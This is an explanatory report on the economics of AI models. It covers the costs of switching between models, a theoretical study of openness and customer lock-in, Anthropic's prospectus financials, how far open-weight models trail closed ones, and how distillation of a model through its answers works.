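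Some founders have done better by selling something a chatbot doesn't include. The paper-writing company now arranges contacts with journals and tutors students. Others charge businesses for delivering a promised result, which involves them in the customer's daily operations and makes them harder to replace. This work needs people, so it is likely to grow more slowly than software and earn less on each sale. The founder whose workflow startup lost its investors released a free, open-source design agent soon after Anthropic entered that market. Nearly 50,000 people starred it on GitHub within a week, and it already earns more than the workflow product did.

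## How easily can a customer change models?

An application's maker can change models by pointing its software at a different API. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, which gives customers one API for hundreds of models, charges 5.5% on the credits they buy. The invented contract-review application spends $4,800 a month on inference, so its fee would be $264 a month. The larger cost is the work of getting a new model to do the job as reliably as the old one.

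### What the customer has to redo

| What the customer has built up | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Scored examples and tests | Carry over, but the customer has to run them all again |
| Prompts | Mostly carry over, with some repairs |
| Tool descriptions and harness settings | Still work, but may suit the new model badly |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for one model) | Need retraining |
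| Staff's knowledge of the model's habits and usual mistakes | Partly out of date |

The tests are the most valuable of these because they show what else needs repair. Tursio's old prompts failed in places on GPT-4.1, and without tests the company would have learned of the failures from its customers. A company that changes models may also need a different harness, since the best one varies from model to model.

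A customer can keep more of its work when switching between closely related models. DeepSeek built one of its open-weight models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the same training software works with both. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that had customized the Qwen model could keep that software and much of its testing, but would have to retrain its adapters and check the results.

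Computing is a small part of the cost of changing models. Xu and colleagues cite a project in which two hours of retraining a small model to choose headlines cost about $3, but the researchers rated the engineering effort as high. Xu and colleagues also cite a16z's survey of 100 chief information officers, in which spending on prompts, guardrails and agent workflows made changing models more costly.

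Much of this work takes about as long for a small application as for a large one. Suppose a rival model is 30% cheaper and just as good, and moving the contract-review application to it costs $10,000. The move saves $1,440 a month, so recovering the cost takes about seven months, and a better model will probably have appeared by then. An application with a hundred times the usage recovers the same cost in about two days. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, similarly reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automating work with AI.

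### How customers behave

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks the use of 249 models from January 11 to April 11, 2025, based on OpenRouter's published counts of the tokens each model processed. Use of an improved model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks, which suggests that switching is easy. But the new model's users mostly didn't seem to come from rival developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without any clear drop in the use of other models.

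A new model could do this because the market was growing fast. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in those three months. Even if every customer had kept all its January work on the same model, about four-fifths of April's tokens would have come from new work. A developer could therefore gain a large market share without persuading anyone to leave a rival.

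Demirer and colleagues extended the study to December 2025. The ten models most used on OpenRouter that month had about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

Individual firms changed less than these rankings suggest. Demirer's group found that, among firms buying models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to a little over half in mid-2025. Most firms using several still gave more than 90% of their usage to one, so they were probably trying out the others. The Azure figures are a rough guide to loyalty, because the only widely used models there at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that moved from one OpenAI model to another counted as using two, and a firm that also bought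 Claude elsewhere could count as using one.

More recent data show a similar pattern. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that 35.8% of applications used at least two models in the latest month, and the rest used only one. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so customers elsewhere may well use several models even less often.

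Fradkin did find that four popular applications, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, each used a mix of models. But the mix may come from thousands of people who each stick to one favorite. Popular applications also have the most to gain from testing several models, for the reason the $10,000 example shows.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and inferred "low switching friction" from how quickly new open-weight models gained users. They work for OpenRouter, which earns fees by making switching easy, and for a16z. Their data complicate this conclusion, because some models kept a group of early users far longer than those who arrived later. They attribute this to the models suiting what those early users needed at the time.

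Customers can also be slow to switch when switching requires no rework. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host charging 10% less got only about 11% more tokens. Part of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which chooses hosts partly on price, so the customers themselves were probably even less responsive. Some may have had good reasons to stay, such as a host's reliability, and customers may respond more over a longer period.

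Fradkin gives an example of loyalty that is harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers still used Claude more. The data end less than three weeks after Google released its model, and Google limited access at first, so customers had little time to switch. But programmers may also have liked something about Claude that the benchmark didn't measure, or used tools that worked best with it.

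### A theory of how owners keep customers

Customers learn an AI model by using it, so its owner can try to create switching costs before a rival arrives. In a paper revised in November 2026, Xu and colleagues use a purely theoretical model of the market to work out when this is profitable. The market has an incumbent developer, an application maker that builds on the incumbent's AI model, and an entrant that later offers an AI model of equal underlying quality.

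In the first period, the incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be. Openness covers the information, tools and rights that make an AI model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. The application maker then decides how much work to put into adapting the AI model, and more work brings more use. In the second period, the entrant arrives with a low fee, and the application maker chooses whichever AI model earns it more.

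What happened in the first period affects this choice through two kinds of knowledge. Public knowledge, such as published tools and configurations, comes from the incumbent's openness and makes the entrant's AI model cheaper to adapt. Model-specific experience comes from use and makes only the incumbent's AI model cheaper to adapt. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the application maker stays with the incumbent when

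learning strength × first-period use ≥ first-period openness.

Learning strength is how much each unit of use lowers the later cost of adapting the same AI model. Greater openness increases use, which builds experience, but openness helps the entrant more than it helps the incumbent.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, makes its AI model fully open and lets the customer leave in the second period. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee to encourage heavy use, which builds enough experience to keep the customer even though the model is fairly open.

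### Why openness falls and then rises

In one of the paper's examples, the application maker earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5. The formulas give these profits for the incumbent over both periods:

| Learning strength | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
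| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 |

With weak learning (0.10), the incumbent would have to cut openness to 0.14 to keep the customer at the high fee. Doing so would lose it 4.2 in fees now and gain it only 3.2 later, so it chooses Harvest.

At 0.20, keeping the customer is barely worthwhile. Under full openness, first-period use would be about 3.1, and 0.20 × 3.1 is about 0.6, far less than the 1.5 by which openness helps the entrant. If the incumbent cuts openness to 0.33, use falls to about 1.7, and 0.20 × 1.7 is about 0.34, just enough to keep the customer. The incumbent gives up 3.65 in fees now and gains 3.75 later.

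At 0.26, experience is valuable enough to justify the low fee, which raises first-period use to 5.4. Since 0.26 × 5.4 is about 1.41, the incumbent can be almost fully open and still keep the customer. It earns only 2.7 in the first period but 6.8 in the second.

An incumbent may therefore be very open either because it expects to lose the customer or because it is confident of keeping them. The fee is a better clue, since it is five times as high when the incumbent expects to lose the customer. Xu and colleagues mention that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 and then kept those of Muse Spark private in 2026. That resembles a move from Harvest to Defend, but Meta could have had many other reasons.

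### The openness trap

Suppose a government requires full openness when learning strength is 0.26. Openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the customer then leaves in the second period, whatever fee it paid in the first. The incumbent no longer has a reason to charge the low fee, so it switches to Harvest and charges 2.5 instead of 0.5. First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1.

Welfare is the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users. It falls by 13.0 in the first period but rises by 8.4 in the second, because the entrant's AI model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare drops about 3%, from 158.7 to 154.2, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

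In this example, the trap is narrow because the rule lowers welfare only if learning strength is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range studied. At 0.20, where the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend, the rule raises welfare from 56 to 154. A regulator who didn't know the learning strength would have little reason to reject the rule based on these numbers, though other fees and costs could widen the trap.

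The trap also depends on some strong assumptions. The application maker considers only its current profit when it decides how much to adapt an AI model, so it never holds back to avoid becoming dependent. Public knowledge also has to help the entrant a lot. In this example, the trap disappears if that help is less than two-thirds as strong as the main version assumes. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25 and learning strength of 0.26, the trap disappears if each unit of use costs the application maker an extra 0.25, which is 5% of its revenue. Low entry costs can make the rule more harmful, but the rule can help when the incumbent had been using limited openness to keep the entrant out.

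A developer can also keep a customer by buying it, as SpaceX did with Cursor. In the paper's version of such a merger, the combined firm pays no internal fee, so it adapts its AI model more, but it gives up the entrant's AI model. The merger raises welfare when learning is strong but can lower it when learning is weak. Letting part of the firm use the entrant's AI model does better than forbidding it.

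### How much experience carries over?

The most important assumption is that experience with one AI model is useless with another. Xu and colleagues relax it in an extension and find that the trap disappears even if experience helps only about a fiftieth as much with the entrant's AI model as with the incumbent's. At about a fifteenth, Dominate is no longer the best strategy at any learning strength they study. Both figures are for the example above.

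Much of what a team learns from one model probably helps it with the next, since GEPA's prompts and Tursio's both kept most of their value on a different model. These results can't be used to estimate the theory's learning strength, because they measure answers and the theory concerns the cost of adapting a model. Fixing the last few failures may also take most of the work. Even so, it would be surprising if less than a fiftieth of what the team learned carried over.

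The usage data are harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 mostly replaced Claude 3.5, and most applications use one model, as they would if customers' experience were tied to one family of models. But customers would behave the same way if they preferred Claude for coding, or if their application worked well enough that testing other models wasn't worth the trouble. The rapid turnover among leading developers suggests that many customers choose a model again when they start new work, which limits how much a model's owner gains by keeping their old work. New models are also often better than the ones they replace, which gives customers a reason to switch that the theory excludes by assuming equal quality.

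Xu and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could settle whether experience with one model makes it costly to switch to another. Researchers would randomly assign comparable teams different amounts of practice with one model, then give them new tasks on that model or a rival model and measure the cost of reaching the same quality. If practice reduced costs equally on both models, experience would create no switching cost.

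Application makers can lower their switching costs by keeping their scored examples separate from any one model and occasionally running them on a second one, which costs little beyond the tokens and some staff time. For model owners, switching costs probably protect existing business for a few months at a time, and longer with small customers for whom moving isn't worth the effort. In a market that grew fivefold in three months, that protects only a small part of future sales.

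## Does owning a model bring lasting profit?

Customers often reconsider which model to use when they start new work, so a model's owner can't rely for long on its existing customers. The owner's profit depends on how quickly its best model loses value and how much a better one costs. The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, and from an amendment a week later that added third-quarter results.

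### How fast a model loses value

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price of a given capability falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a model's owner charges $10 for a piece of work that no other model can do. At that rate, the market price of the same work would fall to $2.77 after six months, 77 cents after a year and 6 cents after two. If the owner matched the market price and sold the same amount every month, its total revenue from the model would be slightly less than five months of revenue at the opening price. To keep its revenue level, it would have to increase its sales volume 13-fold every year or release a better model.

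The rate of price decline varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates. In one, token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions but only 3.23-fold on questions from a 2024 competition. At the slower rate, the $10 service would still cost about $3.10 after a year.

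A falling price doesn't always mean a falling profit margin, because some of the decline comes from better chips and more efficient models, which also reduce the owner's costs. The margin disappears only if a competitor offers equivalent work at close to cost.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Competition that reduces a model owner's profit is most likely to come from open-weight models, because a company that hosts one doesn't have to recover the cost of training it.

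In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private, by an average of four months on an index of general capability. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

The latest measurement, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Safety Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In September, the gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. These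 tests differ too much from the general index to show whether the gap is growing.

Measuring lag in months can also make a model seem closer to the frontier than it is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had matched a score GPT-5.4 reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. The calculation doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to make up those nine points.

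Benchmarks could also overstate how useful open-weight models are, but there is now some evidence from paid work to support the scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open-weight models are sometimes only slightly cheaper. In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

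### The argument that models are a commodity

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026), Jared Grogan argues that owning a model does not bring lasting profit. His argument concerns pre-training, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers hoped that the expense would keep rivals out. Grogan puts the cost at about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

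Most of the text used to train models is on the public internet, and researchers have published many of the training methods. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million for R1, which Grogan considers at least as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pre-training than GPT-4.5 and got a better model by putting more work into the later stages of training. Grogan concludes that a big pre-training budget no longer protects a model's owner from competitors.

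Grogan also tries to explain why investors valued model developers so highly. A cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer spends the money on that company's machines, so the investment comes back as revenue. The spending then helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February 2026 reported that its stake was worth $60.6 billion.

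The $6 million figure is weak support for the argument because it covers only the final training run of the model underlying R1. DeepSeek's technical report excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. GPT-5 also shows that developers found a better use for their computing, not that they needed less of it. The finding that followers catch up within months is much stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on what DeepSeek spent.

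Companies that build applications have so far not displaced the developers whose models they use, although Grogan expected them to. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third.

### The argument for the laboratory

Even if every model soon becomes a commodity, a defender of model owners can argue that lasting profit goes to the laboratory that keeps producing new ones, much as a drug company relies on new drugs after its old patents expire. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly interprets the small gap to mean that it would be hard to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them.

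Anthropic's sales fit this description closely. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, gives the same share and thinks new models set off growth. Open-weight models also take about six months to catch up, but Anthropic's customers would have moved to its newer models even if no open-weight models existed.

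Several things could help a leading laboratory stay ahead. It can spread the cost of research over more sales and sign contracts for computing power before rivals do. Its experienced researchers know which approaches failed, and little of that knowledge is in published papers, though they can take it to a competitor. It can also learn from users' work where its model goes wrong, and even Grogan concedes that data from serving customers may be a moat. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and Google can put its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software.

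AI could also make a lead easier to keep, because if a laboratory's models do much of its research, a better model helps it build the next one sooner. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads this strategy as Anthropic's core business plan and says that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But OpenAI and Google can do the same, and open-weight developers can also use their own models for research, so the effect on the gap is hard to predict.

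### What a finished model earns

The accounts allow a rough test of both arguments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's money divided as follows:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.4 |
| Gross profit | 13.9 |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Everything else, including sales and administration | −4.9 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

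The revenue, serving cost and research figures come from Kahn, the operating loss comes from Rijo, and "everything else" is the remainder. The $9.7 billion for research probably includes salaries and other expenses, although Kahn describes it as computing costs. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in those six months, including what it used to serve customers.

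In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo presents Anthropic's 85% gross margin as an answer to people who doubted the business. The margin was only about 12% a year earlier, in the first half of 2025. Revenue was then $1.16 billion, and serving customers cost about $1 billion, an estimate based on Kahn's report that this cost rose 135% over the following year.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are already a commodity, because a company selling a commodity shouldn't be able to charge more than six times its direct costs. The margin could be somewhat overstated if Anthropic, like Perplexity, records part of the cost of its free users outside direct costs, but correcting for that would be unlikely to remove most of it.

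Falling prices reduced Anthropic's revenue much less than the 13-fold rate might suggest. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If all of Anthropic's prices had fallen at the 13-fold rate, they would have dropped 47% in a quarter and reduced revenue by about $5.5 billion. Anthropic mostly avoided this by replacing its models, so that customers got better work for a similar price per token. The $600 million excludes revenue lost from any customers who moved to cheaper suppliers.

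### Paying for the next model

A model can earn far more than it cost to train while its owner loses money. In a hypothetical example, a company spends a year training each model and the next year selling it. Each model earns a gross profit of twice its training cost but costs four times as much to train as the one before. The company loses money every year until the fourth, when it stops raising its training budget.

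| Year | Gross profit on the finished model | Cost of training the next one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

Each model brings in gross profit of twice its training cost, yet the company's losses grow until its training budget stops growing. After the first year, the company makes a profit only if gross profit per dollar of training exceeds the factor by which the training budget grows. Here gross profit per dollar is 2 and the growth factor is 4 until the last year, when it falls to 1.

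The table's final row is also the most doubtful. It depends on customers continuing to buy after the company stops spending more, even if its rivals don't stop. Lorica has a similar concern about Anthropic, that cutting research might raise margins for a while but could give competitors an opening.

Anthropic seems to be near the break-even point in this example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost roughly $7.4 billion in 2025, calculated from Sacra's figures and the ratio of sales to compute in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Gross profit in the first half of 2026 was 1.9 times that amount. At the same pace, gross profit for the full year would be nearly four times the 2025 spending, which fits with a company that roughly broke even. This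 comparison is loose because some of the 2025 spending served customers and some of the models on sale in 2026 also used computing from 2026.

The quarterly results have moved between profit and loss. The first-quarter compute and operating figures in this table come from subtracting later quarters from Sacra's and Rijo's totals.

| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
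|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute costs by $4.3 billion. It blamed its loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

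Anthropic's net losses are misleading because most of them came from an accounting charge. It lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, and Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, gives its 2025 loss as $42 billion. Investors held notes that could convert into shares, so the amount Anthropic owed them rose with the company's value. The charge used no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

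The cash also counts against Grogan's circular financing argument, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so its customers are now paying for its computing.

This evidence suggests that a leading model earns a very high profit for about half a year. The lasting asset is the ability to replace the model, which only a few companies can afford to do. It is still unclear whether those companies will keep much profit after paying for the replacements, because Anthropic has been near break-even for only three quarters, during an extraordinary boom.

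### Contracts that outlast the models

Anthropic's long contracts will make it harder for the company to slow down. It has promised to pay $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about equal to a year of sales at the third-quarter level. Roughly $447.5 billion in total falls due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year.

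If Anthropic's sales stopped growing at $68 billion a year, they would fall about $37 billion a year short of those average payments, before paying staff. Its $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit would then last less than four years. Anthropic might cancel or resell some of the capacity, but Tully counted $630 billion of contracts in the original prospectus and found that the company couldn't cancel 70% of them by value.

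Customers have promised far less in return. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn writes that it has been offering large customers lower token prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. Such commitments would limit customers' freedom to leave. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may have to cut token prices and says it expects its growth to slow.

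The company doesn't depend on any one customer. Its five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. But it does depend on a few sellers. According to Lorica, the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its first-half revenue. Those companies also supply its computing, and Google sells a competing model.

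Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes this to model quality, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. That supports the argument that profits go to whoever is ahead, although 47% growth in a bad quarter suggests that a company that falls behind doesn't lose all its business at once. Some customers left for other reasons. Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

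### OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. These figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic did about as badly as OpenAI in 2025. Excluding the accounting charge, it lost about $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it spent roughly $2.70 for every dollar of revenue. Within six months it was making an operating profit. OpenAI's 2025 loss therefore may not mean that its business can't work, and Anthropic's recovery may not be permanent.

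Chinese developers that publish their weights have to compete with other companies that sell access to the same models. Fireworks, an American company, hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3 for customers who want their data to stay in the United States. Moonshot may gain reputation and users when companies such as Fireworks and Cursor build on its models, but it gives up much of the control over price that Anthropic has.

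Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and also trades as Zhipu, reported revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) and a loss of 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) for the first half of 2025 in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Its revenue has probably grown a lot since then, after the release of GLM-5.3 and the surge in demand for open-weight models. Still, Z.ai came within months of the frontier while earning very little. This seriously weakens the argument that the cost of development will keep competitors out, because investors or governments may go on paying for models that lose money.

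### Who keeps the money?

Each layer of the industry pays the one below it, so adding up their revenues would count the same money several times. No single set of accounts divides the total among the layers, but individual companies' figures give a rough picture.

| Layer | Companies | Revenue in a quarter | Gross margin | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | Nvidia's accounts |
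| Cloud | Anthropic's computing suppliers | up to $9.9 billion, from Anthropic alone | unknown | Anthropic's prospectus, through Sacra |
| Models | Anthropic | $17.0 billion | 85% in the first half of 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, through Sacra and Kahn |
| Applications | 32 leading startups, without OpenAI and Anthropic | about $2.2 billion | about 45% | The Information's count of revenue and ICONIQ's survey of margins |

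The applications row is the least certain. Its figures come from dividing annualized revenue by four and applying a margin from a different group of companies. The row includes some startups that develop their own models and leaves out large public companies such as Microsoft.

Nvidia's gross profit for the quarter was about $87 billion, five times Anthropic's revenue. Part of the difference is timing. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers a chip, while the buyer hopes to earn the money back over several years. If AI revenue grows enough, model and application companies will earn back some of what they have already spent. If it doesn't, chip sales will fall, and today's division of profit will have exaggerated the strength of Nvidia's position.

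Anthropic has a higher gross margin than Nvidia, but it spends 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on research. Nvidia spends a much smaller share of its revenue on designing its next chip. Most of the gross profit from selling models therefore goes to the companies that supply computing.

OpenAI was an extreme case of this. Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Microsoft's share was more than OpenAI collected from all its customers in 2025. Grogan's account of circular financing fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic in 2026.

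Anthropic is trying to keep more of its revenue by taking over part of its suppliers' role. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, because cloud companies bought the machines and rented them out. It now plans to buy the chips itself for some data centers that other companies operate, according to Tully, who puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. This could save Anthropic the cloud companies' markup, and it expects the new capacity to be cheaper than what it rents at short notice. But it would be left owning expensive machines if its customers moved to another model.

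## How much of a model can be copied through its answers?

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still buy its answers and train another model on them, a process called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. A new frontier model earns most of its revenue in about half a year, so its owner could lose a lot if distillation helps rivals catch up even a month sooner.

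Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, and about how much they gain.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company has a modest model and wants it to answer questions about supplier contracts nearly as well as a frontier model does.

1. The company collects questions. It can take them from textbooks or from its own users, or ask a model to write them. Ten thousand near-identical questions teach little more than one, so variety matters.
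2. It sends each question to the teacher and saves the answer, including the reasoning behind it if the teacher shows any.
3. It discards bad answers. Software can check a calculation or run a program, but a lawyer or another model has to judge whether an answer about a contract is right.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time. The student has normally gone through pre-training already, so it starts with a command of language and a good deal of knowledge, and this stage only adjusts its weights.
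5. The company can then let the student practice on new questions while the teacher grades its attempts. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high grade.

### What the teacher's probabilities add

People now use "distillation" for almost any training on a stronger model's outputs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, but the term comes from a narrower method. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student model on the teacher model's probabilities instead of its final answers.

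Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score z for every token it could write. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T evens them out. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at the same temperature, the student's training tries to minimize

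loss = −T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this. When the correct answers were known, Hinton's group also added a smaller term that rewarded the student for giving them.

Suppose a contract says prices may rise "by no more than five", and the teacher predicts that the next word is "percent" with probability 90%, "per" (as in "per cent") with 8% and "dollars" with 2%. At a temperature of 2, these become 69%, 21% and 10%. The student learns from this one example that "per" is a reasonable alternative, that "dollars" is possible, and that thousands of other words are not.

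Hinton's group tested this on images of handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set, and a larger one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one setting, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

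A customer of a commercial API usually receives only text. In the example it would see the word "percent" and nothing about the alternatives, so the loss becomes simpler:

loss = −log q(the token that the teacher wrote)

If the student gives "percent" a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51, and at 90% it drops to 0.11. The customer can still learn about the teacher's probabilities from its answers. If it asked the same question a thousand times, about 900 answers would continue with "percent" and about 80 with "per", and the average loss over those answers would be the same as Hinton's at T = 1. Each answer carries less information than the probabilities themselves, so a copier compensates by buying more answers.

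### From copied style to copied reasoning

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident, well-organized style without much of its ability. The researchers trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. People who compared the answers rated the copies as competitive with ChatGPT. But on more targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The researchers concluded that better base models would help open developers more than imitation would.

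Results improved sharply in 2025, when copiers began to train on long reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that newer models write before they answer). In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues narrowed about 59,000 questions to 1,000, choosing for quality, difficulty and variety. They collected reasoning traces for these questions from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. The model went from 8 right answers to 17 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school mathematicians, though two of the nine additional right answers came from a technique that makes the model reason for longer.

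DeepSeek did the same on a larger scale with R1, its own reasoning model. It trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that R1 produced.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before distillation | 26.7% |
| s1, trained on 1,000 Gemini traces | 56.7% |
| A 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| A 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
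| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |

These figures come from two research groups whose tests differed slightly. But in DeepSeek's own tests, the model trained on R1's answers easily beat one that learned to reason by trial and error, and it scored within about seven points of R1.

If a contract lets a supplier raise a $50 price by 4% a year, the price can reach $56.24 after three years. A student model that sees only the final figure learns that such questions end in a dollar amount. A reasoning trace also includes the prices after one and two years, $52 and $54.08. The student can already do each of these calculations, but it learns from the trace how to put them together.

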